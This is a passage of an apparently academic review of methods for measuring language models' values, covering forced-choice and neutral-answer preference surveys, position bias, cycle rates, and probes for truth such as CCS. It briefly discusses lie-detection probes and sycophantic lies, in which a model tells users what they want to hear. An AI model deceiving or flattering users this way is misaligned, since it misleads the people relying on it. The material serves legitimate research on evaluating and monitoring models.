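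The results from the two scales fit two explanations of GPT-4o's behavior. In the first, the model is indifferent between countries, and the four-point scale forces it to report a preference it doesn't have. In the second, it has a preference that it doesn't reveal when the scale includes an acceptable neutral answer. Surveys of people have the same problem. A manager might tick "no preference" on a form about the ethnicity of applicants and still favor one group when hiring.

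The neutral answers were unanimous, which suggests that GPT-4o was following a rule. At a temperature of 1, a model that weighed each pair and found the options close would probably stray from the midpoint sometimes. A model that had learned to treat all human lives as equal would choose the midpoint every time, despite any faint associations it had with particular countries. If GPT-4o learned such a rule, its neutral answers reflect a value, a commitment to equality, rather than just a lack of preference. That commitment may predict the model's conduct better than the hierarchy does, though neither scale tests this.

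Unequal numbers would distinguish the accounts better. Suppose the question offers a choice between one Japanese life, five American lives and "no preference". A model that really valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would choose the one Japanese life, and a model that valued lives equally would choose the five Americans. Choosing "no preference" would fit neither and suggest that the model was avoiding the subject.

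A neutral option doesn't always matter this much. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had models compare pairs of cover letters for technology jobs. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The models used rating scales of four, five or six points, of which only the five-point scale has a midpoint. Changing the scale had a statistically detectable effect on five of the six cultural dimensions, but the effects were small, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.09 between the average ratings on the three scales. So the stark result for countries probably depends on the subject. Developers have far more reason to train a model not to rank nationalities than to train it to be neutral about the tone of a cover letter.

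### Neutral answers about abstract values

A larger experiment allowed neutral answers to questions about values instead of lives. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which an earlier benchmark had drawn from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. To collect stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values should take priority when they conflict, covering every pair in both orders and in five wordings. The models could choose either value, say that both matter equally, or say that it depends.

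The models chose these neutral options in 48.2% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model, and so declined to rank the values. A forced-choice format would have recorded a preference for one value in each of those cases.

To test whether the models' stated priorities match their choices in context, the researchers also gave them 3,000 written dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In each dilemma, the model plays an AI system, such as one monitoring a clinical trial. Each action is labeled with the values it serves, so choosing an action counts as a win for its values and a loss for those of the rejected action. An Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, turns these wins and losses into a ranking of the 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues call the results revealed preferences, although the model is still only answering hypothetical questions.

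They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. The result depended heavily on where they allowed neutral answers:

| Stated-preference questions | Dilemmas | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two options only | Two options only | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Two options only | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
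| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the second row comes from leaving neutral answers out of the rankings. The remaining comparisons, in which a model chose a side even though it could have declined, better predicted its choices in the dilemmas. So the forced answers evidently mix real priorities with filler that obscures them.

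The third row is harder to interpret because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. Removing those answers leaves rankings based on very few choices, which will correlate poorly with anything. Mahajan and colleagues accept that the correlation becomes unreliable in this condition, even though they excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers. They also take the abstentions as a sign that many models have no clean ordering of values in context.

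That seems right for these questions, but they invite the answer "it depends". A thoughtful person asked whether privacy matters more than truthfulness would also say that, and could still choose between a kayak and a horse. Answering "equally" gives two options the same rank, while answering "it depends" leaves their relative rank open until someone supplies the details. A high rate of "it depends" answers is evidence against completeness, but it doesn't show that the comparisons a model does make are inconsistent.

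Abstention also varies widely between model families. Llama models mostly kept choosing a side, while Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, answered "equal" about 70% of the time. These differences may reflect how developers train their models to handle contested questions more than the strength of the models' preferences. If so, a neutral answer is no more direct a measure of preference than a forced one. Survey researchers have the same worry about people, who may choose a middle option to avoid the effort of thinking.

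Among the 16 models with an independent capability score, more capable models had a closer match in the second row (rank correlation 0.58). This trend did not appear with forced choice throughout (−0.2). These results would fit the view that values become more definite with scale, but 16 models is a small sample, and another measure of correlation gave 0.42, which was not statistically significant.

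The researchers put each model's stated ranking of 16 values into its system prompt and told it to resolve the dilemmas by always favoring the higher-ranked value. The match between ranking and choices improved for a few models but worsened for many, and it fell consistently for Claude models. Even in the system prompt, a written ranking evidently had limited control over the choices.

### Rewording the questions

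If the format created the preferences, changing the format should change them. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questionnaire into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, altered its capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?", and the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue", "1" and "2" or "X" and "Y". They also placed the question after material from software engineering tasks, including code, a bug description and the model's own attempted fix. In every case, the fitted utilities correlated strongly with those from the other versions. Utilities fitted at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99.

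These checks rule out the possibility that the ranking comes from the wording of one English sentence or from a reaction to the letter "A". But the paper compares the correlations with a baseline of randomly generated utilities, which any model would beat if it could tell a gift from a catastrophe in each language.

Khan and colleagues found much more sensitivity to format in a different test. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and changed only the direction of the answer scale or whether the model had to reply with a number or the text of an answer. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries' average answers, which is 0.114 on a scale of 0 to 1.

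The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options, which removes much of the effect of reversing a list. Their outcomes also range from a horse to an asteroid strike, and a correlation across such a wide range can be high even when the utilities of similar outcomes shift considerably.

Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities from two wordings will then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.92, which most people would call robust. Comparing the gap between two outcomes across the two wordings involves four of these errors, so the gap will typically change by 0.3 × √4 = 0.6. With the slope of 0.5 from the earlier example, a change of that size multiplies or divides the exchange rate by exp(0.6/0.5), or about 3.3.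 A ten-to-one rate could easily become three to one or thirty-three to one in another wording, even though the overall correlation is still about 0.92.

So the robustness checks support the broad ranking far better than they support the exchange rates. To defend the rates in the same way, the researchers would need to recompute them for each wording and report how much they vary.

### "Always A" as a sign of indifference

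Even large models sometimes choose the same letter when the two options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues looked at pairs for which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no firm preference and found that GPT-4o tended to answer "A" while Claude strongly favored "B". They argue that the models have learned to express indifference this way when the format has no option for it, much as a person who doesn't care might always take the first item on a menu.

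If that is correct, it answers part of the critics' case, because a model can stay neutral on the questionnaire by picking the same letter every time.

The researchers describe two results as strong evidence that order effects express indifference. First, when GPT-4o chose between money and a car, it answered "A" in both orders at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000. Second, for many models, averaging over the two orders before fitting the utilities gives clearly better held-out accuracy than leaving the order effect in.

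Averaging over both orders would improve the fit for almost any steady tendency to pick one letter. A Thurstonian model assigns utilities to outcomes and has no term for their position. If the order effect stays in the data, an outcome seems to gain or lose value depending on where it appears, which counts as inconsistency in the fit. Averaging cancels most of this effect, so accuracy improves whether the language model was expressing indifference, paying poor attention to the options or repeating a quirk of its training.

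Averaging over the two option orders can also make a real preference look like indifference. Suppose a model would choose x over y 69% of the time if the labels had no effect. In Thurstonian terms, this is a utility difference of 0.5 when the noise term equals 1. Suppose the model also has a bias toward the letter "A" worth 2 units of utility. It then chooses x with probability Φ(2.5), or 99%, when x is option A, and Φ(−1.5), or 7%, when x is option B. The average is 53%, which looks like a near-tie.

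The car example fits this account equally well. A fixed bias toward "A" determines the answer only when the options are close in value, so its effect too would appear at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000.

Testing more amounts of money would make the example more informative. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $3,500. If answering this way expressed indifference, the model would be indifferent between $3,000 and the car, and between the car and $3,500. A consistent ranking would then require it to be indifferent between $3,000 and $3,500, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this pattern insensitivity to sweetening, meaning that a small improvement to one option doesn't make the agent prefer it. The pattern suggests that the agent hasn't ranked the options, rather than that it ranks them equally. The published example has only three amounts, so it doesn't show whether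 GPT-4o is indifferent only around one amount or picks by letter across a wide range.

The countries experiment provides some evidence against the indifference account. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries when that option was available. Khan and colleagues also had it answer on a four-point scale, with the countries in both orders. If it were indifferent and expressed indifference by favoring the option in one position, its answers should have canceled out across the two orders and left every country close to 0.50. Instead, a hierarchy appeared. At least for these questions, either a neutral answer doesn't mean indifference, which weakens the critics' use of the midpoint, or a forced scale doesn't turn indifference into a tie, which weakens the claim that forced choice already allows for neutrality.

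### Firm answers and orderly answers

The objection to forced choice is that the format makes faint tendencies look like firm preferences and that it creates the consistency between separate answers. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

The first charge is well supported. Imagine a shopper who doesn't care which of two identical cereals she buys but always picks the blue box. Twenty purchases would give a confidence of 100%, and a Thurstonian model would put the two boxes far apart, because it infers distance from how reliably one option wins. The model cannot distinguish a strong preference from a weak but reliable tie-breaker. This could easily have happened with the countries, where a slight association might decide every forced answer and then, after an exponential is applied, appear as a ratio of ten to one.

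Forcing a model to choose guarantees an answer for each pair, but it doesn't make the answers consistent with each other. A model that chose at random when forced would often produce loops, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Having a sensible reason for each choice wouldn't rule out loops either. Suppose a model judges gifts by resale value, ease of care and companionship, and picks whichever option wins on two of the three. If it ranks them horse, kayak, parrot for resale value; kayak, parrot, horse for ease of care; and parrot, horse, kayak for companionship, then it will pick the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the parrot and the parrot over the horse.

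Forced answers can form a single order only if whatever breaks the ties also puts the outcomes in an order. A ten-line program that always picks the option with more letters does this. On this point, critics can therefore claim at most that the format may bring out an order unrelated to what the model values. That order would still have to come from the model, and offering a neutral option can't by itself show what the order reflects.

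The question format doesn't determine how a model ranks outcomes, either, because the same format can produce very different rankings when the model takes on a different persona, meaning the character whose preferences its answers express. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer forced choices as various American politicians by opening the prompt with a line such as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump.

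The two charges also predict different results when a model can decline to choose. If forced choice only exaggerates weak preferences, a neutral option should remove many comparisons and leave the rest in much the same order. If forced choice creates the order, the remaining choices should be inconsistent. Mahajan and colleagues found that stated preferences matched the dilemmas more closely after they dropped neutral answers, which favors the first prediction. However, their test covers only 16 abstract values and measures that match, not how often the remaining choices form loops.

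## Whether values have the structure that lets truth be found

A model's activations might show what its ranking reflects even if a neutral option can't, but researchers would need a way to recognize a value among everything else the activations encode. For truth, some researchers hoped that logic would be enough to recognize it.

### What makes truth a good target

A researcher who finds a direction in a model's activations can use logic to test whether it is a truth direction. "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals" must fall on opposite sides. "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" must fall on the true side if both halves do, and on the false side otherwise. For simple statements like these, the researcher can also look up the answers and check the direction against them.

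Burns and colleagues built CCS on the rule about negation and tried to do without labels. People can label statements about capital cities, but a model may one day encode facts that its developers can't check, and the developers would most want to compare its output with what it encodes in those cases. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has a "special structure" because few other features of a model would pass the same consistency tests, so a search for consistency would find truth.

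### How CCS works

The method turns a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, x+ ending in "Yes" and x− ending in "No". The researcher runs both through the model and records their activations, then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the search for truth could instead find which text ends in "Yes", since exactly one text in each pair has that property too.

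A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds a penalty unless at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Some examples:

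| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe that denies that cats are mammals (the second row) does as well as one that affirms it, because the loss contains no information about cats. A probe could therefore get every question wrong and still have a perfect score. Burns and colleagues describe a fix that uses conjunctions. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so their conjunction must be false. The side where the probe puts the conjunction is then the false side. In their experiments, they took a shortcut and used whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy.

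CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for their tendency to favor one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. The direction CCS found also worked on other tasks, with an average accuracy of 71.8% when Burns and colleagues trained CCS only on whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative.

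These results suggest that something close to truth is easy to find in the activations, but that the consistency rule contributes little to finding it. Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most, to the differences between the paired activations. This method had no rule about probabilities adding up to 1, and it was right 70.1% of the time.

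### Other features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. Such a probe would give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text a probability of 0 if the question has a z, and the reverse if it doesn't. It would therefore answer "Yes" when asked whether zebras are mammals but "No" when asked the same about cats. Its loss is zero because the two probabilities in every pair add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so a probe for truth could not have a lower loss.

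The proof shows that such probes exist, but as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. They argue that the outcome depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a similar point about the subtraction step, which removes the most salient difference within each pair, the one between "Yes" and "No". CCS then relies on the next most salient difference being knowledge.

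To test their explanation, Farquhar and colleagues had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, judge whether movie reviews were positive. They added a distracting word to the end of each prompt, using "Banana" for a random half and "Shed" for the other half. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA and a clustering method sorted the prompts by their last word instead. Many CCS probes did too, with 100% accuracy, and only a probe's random starting point determined whether it did.

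Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a direction for "banana" alone would give them the same probability and therefore a high loss. To get a low loss, the probe has to respond to a combination, such as "positive" with "banana" or "negative" with "shed". A commenter on Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' post about their paper explained that models seem to encode this combination along its own direction, which the subtraction step does not remove.

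Real datasets would not have bananas inserted into them, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested opinions. They told the model that Alice was an expert whom everyone copied, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may only have detected whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" matched. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice naming the topics of several texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion on the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her wrong answers for companies while getting the other topics right, although PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate.

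Alice's beliefs are a more serious problem than the banana because additional logical tests won't rule them out. Representing what people believe helps a model predict text by many different people. An astrologer's beliefs about the planets can follow negation, conjunction and every other rule of logic, so stricter consistency requirements would rule out the letter z but not those beliefs.

In their post, Farquhar and colleagues put the chance that CCS won't directly help with aligning AI systems at over 95%, and gave 70% for the wider family of unsupervised consistency methods. They also built a dataset of statements in which a political stance went with mistaken beliefs, expecting CCS to pick up those beliefs, but got only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of them remained 90% to 95% confident that their hypothesis was right, and one put it at 75%. So there is a strong argument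 but mixed experimental support for the claim that these methods find the beliefs of simulated people. The claim that the methods follow whatever is prominent has much better support.

### Labeled probes and negation

A probe trained on labeled statements doesn't depend on truth being the most prominent feature, but it can still learn something that merely accompanies truth in the training data. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained probes on LLaMA-30B's activations for true and false statements, then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Most of the probes did worse than guessing. They still did surprisingly poorly after some negated statements were added to the training data.

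A probe that does worse than guessing has learned something other than truth. It may respond to whether the words in a sentence belong together. "Paris" and "France" do, so such a probe would give high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on statements paired with their negations. The probes reached a loss close to zero, so they were almost perfectly consistent, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

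### Ranking outcomes by length

Farquhar and colleagues write about knowledge, and the extension of their argument to values is not theirs, but it takes only a small step. For truth, they asked what else satisfies the rule about negation. For values, the question is what else satisfies completeness and transitivity. The program that picks the option with more letters is the easiest answer to work through. Here is how it ranks five outcomes:

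| Outcome | Letters |
|---|---|
| Global poverty falls by a tenth | 26 |
| An asteroid strikes Earth | 22 |
| You receive a parrot | 17 |
| You receive a kayak | 16 |
| You receive a horse | 16 |

The ranking is complete and transitive because letter counts are numbers. The order of the options makes no difference, since a sentence has the same number of letters whether it is option A or option B. The program ranks the kayak and the horse equally, and it ranks an asteroid strike above a parrot, based on letter counts alone.

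Adding noise makes the program look more like a language model. Suppose the program estimates each length with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2 letters. It then chooses the fall in poverty over the asteroid strike with probability Φ(4/√8), or 92%, and the parrot over the horse with probability Φ(1/√8), or 64%. This is a Thurstonian model whose means are the letter counts. With enough comparisons, the fitted utilities would recover the counts, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit. An analyst who saw only the held-out accuracy and the cycle rate for a long and varied list of outcomes could not tell the program from a model with values.

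Nobody suspects GPT-4o of ranking outcomes by length, and rewording the outcomes would expose a model that did. For example, "You are given a horse" has 17 letters, so such a model would rank it equal to the parrot. Translation would be a weaker check than one might expect, because long English sentences usually become long French ones and the two rankings would still correlate.

Rewording doesn't rule out features that depend on meaning. The number of people an outcome affects, for example, stays the same in any wording or language. Ranking outcomes by that number puts the asteroid strike near the top, but the ranking is still complete and transitive, as is any ranking made by assigning numbers to outcomes. Coherence therefore can't show that a ranking measures value, just as a low CCS loss can't show that a probe has found truth.

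### Tying value to a picture of the world

An optimist about probing for values can accept all this and reply that values have more structure than transitivity. Just as entailment connects truths, other relations connect values. The value of a lottery depends on the values and probabilities of its prizes, and the value of a means depends on what it leads to. More of a good thing is better than less. Each of these relations ties a value to the model's beliefs about the world, and a feature unrelated to evaluation is unlikely to satisfy them.

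The letter-counting program fails these tests badly. "A 50% chance that you receive a parrot and a 50% chance that you receive a horse" has 58 letters, so the program ranks it above everything in the table, including the parrot for certain. The expected utility rule gives it a value of 16.5, halfway between the two prizes. The program also ranks $2,000 and $9,000 equally. If the chance that hard work leads to a promotion changes from 70% to 20%, the program's ranking of hard work stays the same, because "70%" is as long as "20%".

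The falling expected-utility errors that Mazeika and colleagues reported are better evidence for a value system than the falling cycle rate, because they rule out more alternatives. But many alternatives remain. Bob, for example, either gets his promotion (a 70% chance if he works hard, 20% if he doesn't) or burns out. If we give burning out a value of 1 and promotion a value of 0, working hard is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and not working hard is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The value of each means equals the expected value of its results, so a model with these values would have no instrumentality loss even though it ranks burning out above promotion.

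The same construction works in general. We can assign any numbers we like to the end states and calculate the value of every lottery and intermediate step from them, without breaking any rule about expected utility or means and ends. The expected number of people affected is one scale we could build this way. The rules of logic have the same limitation. We can call each of a set of unrelated basic statements true or false as we like, as long as we then work out the conjunctions and other compounds correctly.

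Preferences have slightly less useful structure than truth, because reversing all of them breaks none of their rules. A set of utilities that satisfies the expected utility rule still satisfies it when every sign is flipped. With truth, suppose "Paris is in France" is labeled true, while "Paris is in Spain" and the conjunction of the two are labeled false. Swapping all three labels makes the conjunction true although one of its halves is false, which logic forbids. Burns and colleagues could therefore use conjunctions to tell the true side from the false one.

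The rule that more of a good thing is better excludes the reversed ranking, but only after someone has said which things are good. Anyone who says that money and health are good has supplied a label based on what people value.

The optimist can still reasonably argue that very few of the quantities that satisfy these rules on paper will exist inside a language model. A model has no obvious reason to calculate the expected number of letters in an outcome, or to weight an arbitrary scale by its own probabilities. Suppose researchers found a direction in the activations that behaved like expected utility on unfamiliar lotteries and responded correctly when they changed the stated consequences of an action. The natural explanation would be that the direction represents how the model evaluates outcomes. Burns and colleagues made the same kind of assumption about truth, but with a much easier test.

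But Alice can have preferences as well as beliefs. To predict what a cautious character in a novel will do with her savings, a model has to combine what she wants with what she thinks is likely. Its representation of her preferences would satisfy expected utility about as well as she does, preserve the link between means and ends, and show her preferring more money to less. Structure of this kind could therefore distinguish evaluation from the length of a sentence, or even from the number of people affected, but not the model's own evaluations from its representation of somebody else's.

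### The missing label

Farquhar and colleagues could tell that CCS had gone wrong because they knew which reviews were positive, so they could see that the probe was tracking the word "banana". The probe would have looked successful if they had only had its loss to judge by.

No comparable check exists yet for values. A probe that predicts the model's choices would not provide one, because the dispute is about whether those choices express values. Human judgments about which outcomes are good show what people value, which may differ from what the model values. A developer's published principles show what the company wanted the model to value, but training may not have achieved it. A researcher could train a preference into a model and check whether a probe recovers it. That would supply a real label for one preference, though a preference added this way might be easier to find than one that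 arose in ordinary training.

Labels for truth are also indirect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that researchers want to learn what the model knows, but their labels record what the researchers know, and there is no well-defined procedure for labeling the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues say one finding that would change their minds about unsupervised methods is an objective way to tell whether a recovered feature represents the model's own knowledge.

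This gap matters less in practice for simple facts. A capable model almost certainly knows that Paris is in France, so labeling that statement as true also labels what the model knows. We can't similarly assume that a model wants global poverty to fall, because it may only know that people do. To separate the two, we would need outcomes on which the model's values differ from the human values it knows about. Comparable cases are easy to find for truth, because people hold common misconceptions and we can check the facts in an encyclopedia, but there is no such reference for values.

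### Whether truth itself has a single direction

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how successful probing for truth has been. The discussion so far treats it as a success that research on values should copy.

The most pessimistic result comes from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had three modestly sized models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether its answer was correct. The probes worked on their own datasets, but most did much worse on the others. Probes for trivia transferred to other trivia datasets, while those for biology and mathematics mostly didn't transfer.

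They then compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity. Most pairs scored below 0.5, and pairs with more similar directions transferred better (a correlation of 0.59). When they forced each probe to use as few activations as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of their activations. A probe trained on six datasets didn't work well on the seventh, and neither did any weighted sum of the six separate directions.

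"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these figures. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space of the main experiment would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Values of 0.3 or 0.4 would therefore suggest that the tasks share something, though evidently not enough for one probe to replace another.

Bao and colleagues tested several models and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, the test that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had failed. The probes beat chance on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. They infer that the earlier failure was due to the language model rather than the probes, and that more capable models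 represent truth more consistently.

If that is right, it supports optimists about values, who also expect structure to appear as models improve. But beating chance is a weak test, and all the models come from one family, where the larger models are also mostly newer. The choice of layer may also explain part of the failure.

That possibility arises from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), in which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at every layer of four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They scored each probe as Bao and colleagues did, by how reliably it ranks true statements above false ones, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means it ranks every false statement above every true one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward. On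 negated sentences, the same probe scored close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, then recovered in the middle layers. At layer 12, a direction that flips with negation and one that doesn't explained about equal shares of the difference between true and false statements. Bao and colleagues examined the 8B model at around that depth, so they may have probed it before it had finished computing whether a statement was true.

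Probes had more persistent difficulty with harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these sentences scored 0.82, while one trained on sentences listing only two cities scored 0.57 on the five-city lists, barely better than guessing. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The prompt also affected the probe's direction, which became almost orthogonal to the original when the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement.

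Some of these failures are weak evidence about truth directions themselves. Burns and colleagues noted that CCS can work only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and is actually doing so. If a small model can't compute (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) internally, there is no judgment for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' answers, so it is unclear how many of the failures are of this kind. The effect of the prompt fits the same explanation, since a model that is only reading a sentence may not be checking whether it is true. When a question came before the statement, probes trained on single-operation arithmetic transferred perfectly to simple facts.

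Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) partly reconcile these findings in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They tested probes on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Most of the probes transferred well between types but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. They conclude that general and specialized truth directions coexist. They also predicted almost perfectly which probes would transfer (R² = 0.98, against 0.35 for Azizian and colleagues), using a version of cosine similarity that accounts for how much the activations vary in each direction. Ordinary cosine similarity may therefore have made the directions look less related than they are.

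The success of joint training doesn't prove that a general direction exists. Azizian and colleagues found almost the same thing and drew the opposite conclusion. Their probe trained on all seven datasets did nearly as well as the specialized ones, but so did a simple sum of the seven specialized directions. If each direction matters only for its own task, their sum will work on every task without detecting anything the tasks share. Ying and colleagues erased directions from the activations and were able to isolate some that served every domain. Together, the studies make a single universal truth direction unlikely, at least in models of this size, and a partly shared one quite plausible.

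Values could be more unified than truth. A model can judge the truth of a sum and a claim about biology separately because it never has to compare them. But choosing between a kayak and a fall in global poverty requires some common measure, and the fitted utilities suggest that large models apply one fairly consistently. Models might use this measure only when two options appear together, in which case a probe that reads one outcome at a time would miss it.

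## Whether coherence rises with capability under stricter tests

The main evidence for the idea that large models apply a common measure to all outcomes comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who found that the choices of more capable models formed fewer loops and fitted a single ranking better. Three studies from the summer of 2026 tested newer models in ways that help show whether this trend is real and whether more capable models are more coherent or only more decisive.

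### How noise alone changes the cycle rate

As the earlier example with three outcomes showed, noise alone can change a model's cycle rate while its ranking stays the same. Suppose a model ranks x above y and y above z, and picks the higher-ranked option in any comparison with probability p. Its answers form a loop in one direction with probability p × p × (1 − p) and in the other with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p. Together these come to:

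cycle rate = p(1 − p)

With p at 0.9 the cycle rate is 9%, and with p at 0.99 it is about 1%.

Asking each question many times and keeping the majority answer removes most of this noise. The table compares the two methods. A coin flip settles any 10–10 split.

| Chance of picking the higher-ranked option | Cycle rate, one answer per pair | Cycle rate, majority of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
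| 60% | 24% | 15% |
| 75% | 19% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 9% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 1% | practically 0 |

Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether they counted loops in single answers or in majorities, which affects what could explain the loops. If they used single answers, a model with a perfectly consistent ranking would match GPT-4o's rate of about 2.5% by picking its preferred option 97.4% of the time. If they used majorities, ordinary noise can't explain many loops, but near-ties still can, as the 60% row shows. Those loops would also disappear if a model became less indifferent between outcomes. With either method, we would see the rate fall if models of all sizes had equally consistent rankings and the larger ones picked their preferred options more reliably.

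If a language model's preferences really conflict, so that it picks x over y, y over z and z over x, each with probability 0.9, then single answers form a loop 73% of the time, and the majority answers nearly always do when each question is repeated many times. Researchers could test for this kind of conflict by calculating how many loops a fitted Thurstonian model predicts from noise alone and checking whether the language model produces more. The original paper doesn't report this comparison.

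### Newer models and position bias

The trend appears in newer models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers, from Llama 3.1 8B up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because many of these models score close to the maximum on MMLU, they measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several harder benchmarks. They also had the models choose between tasks rather than outcomes involving kayaks and asteroids. In one experiment, a model saw two questions of the kind people post on Quora, picked the one it would prefer to answer, and then had to answer it. In another, it chose between two professional assignments from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark and started on the one it had picked.

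On the Quora questions, the cycle rate fell as capability rose (a correlation of −0.67). For GDPval, the paper's correlations with six alternative measures of capability range from −0.41 to −0.63.

Wang and colleagues apparently asked each model about each pair only once, at a temperature of 1, so these cycle rates include all the noise in the middle column of the table above. In the same models, preference strength, measured as the average distance between the fitted choice probabilities and an even split, also correlated with capability, at 0.51 on Quora and 0.55 on GDPval. Stronger preferences in this sense mean a higher p, which lowers the cycle rate whether or not the rankings improve.

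Position bias adds to the problem. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, but here each pair appeared in only one order, chosen at random. A model that always answered "A" would in effect choose at random and produce cycles 25% of the time. Weaker biases have a smaller effect. On the Elo scale, where 400 points means odds of ten to one, a model with a 300-point preference between two options picks the better one 85% of the time and has a cycle rate of about 13%. If it also has a 400-point bias toward the first position, it picks the better option 67% of the time and its cycle rate rises to about 22%, although its ranking of the options hasn't changed.

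Several models had biases at least this large. On GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points, so between two equally attractive tasks it would favor the first by 257 to 1. When Wang and colleagues removed every model with a bias of 200 points or more, the correlation on Quora weakened only slightly, to −0.60 with 14 models left. On GDPval it shrank to −0.25 with 13 models left and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.42).

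The filtered result shows that the GDPval evidence for the trend depends heavily on models that favor a position, but it doesn't show that the trend is absent. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.70 to 0.35, which includes the values found before filtering. The filter also removed four of the six least capable models, and a trend is harder to detect over a narrower range of capability.

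Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered figures more representative, because a loop is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for predicting which of two tasks a model will pick. But the unfiltered figures are weaker evidence that value systems emerge, because a model that stops favoring the first option has become better at reading the question and may value the same things as before.

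### A stable order with unstable strength

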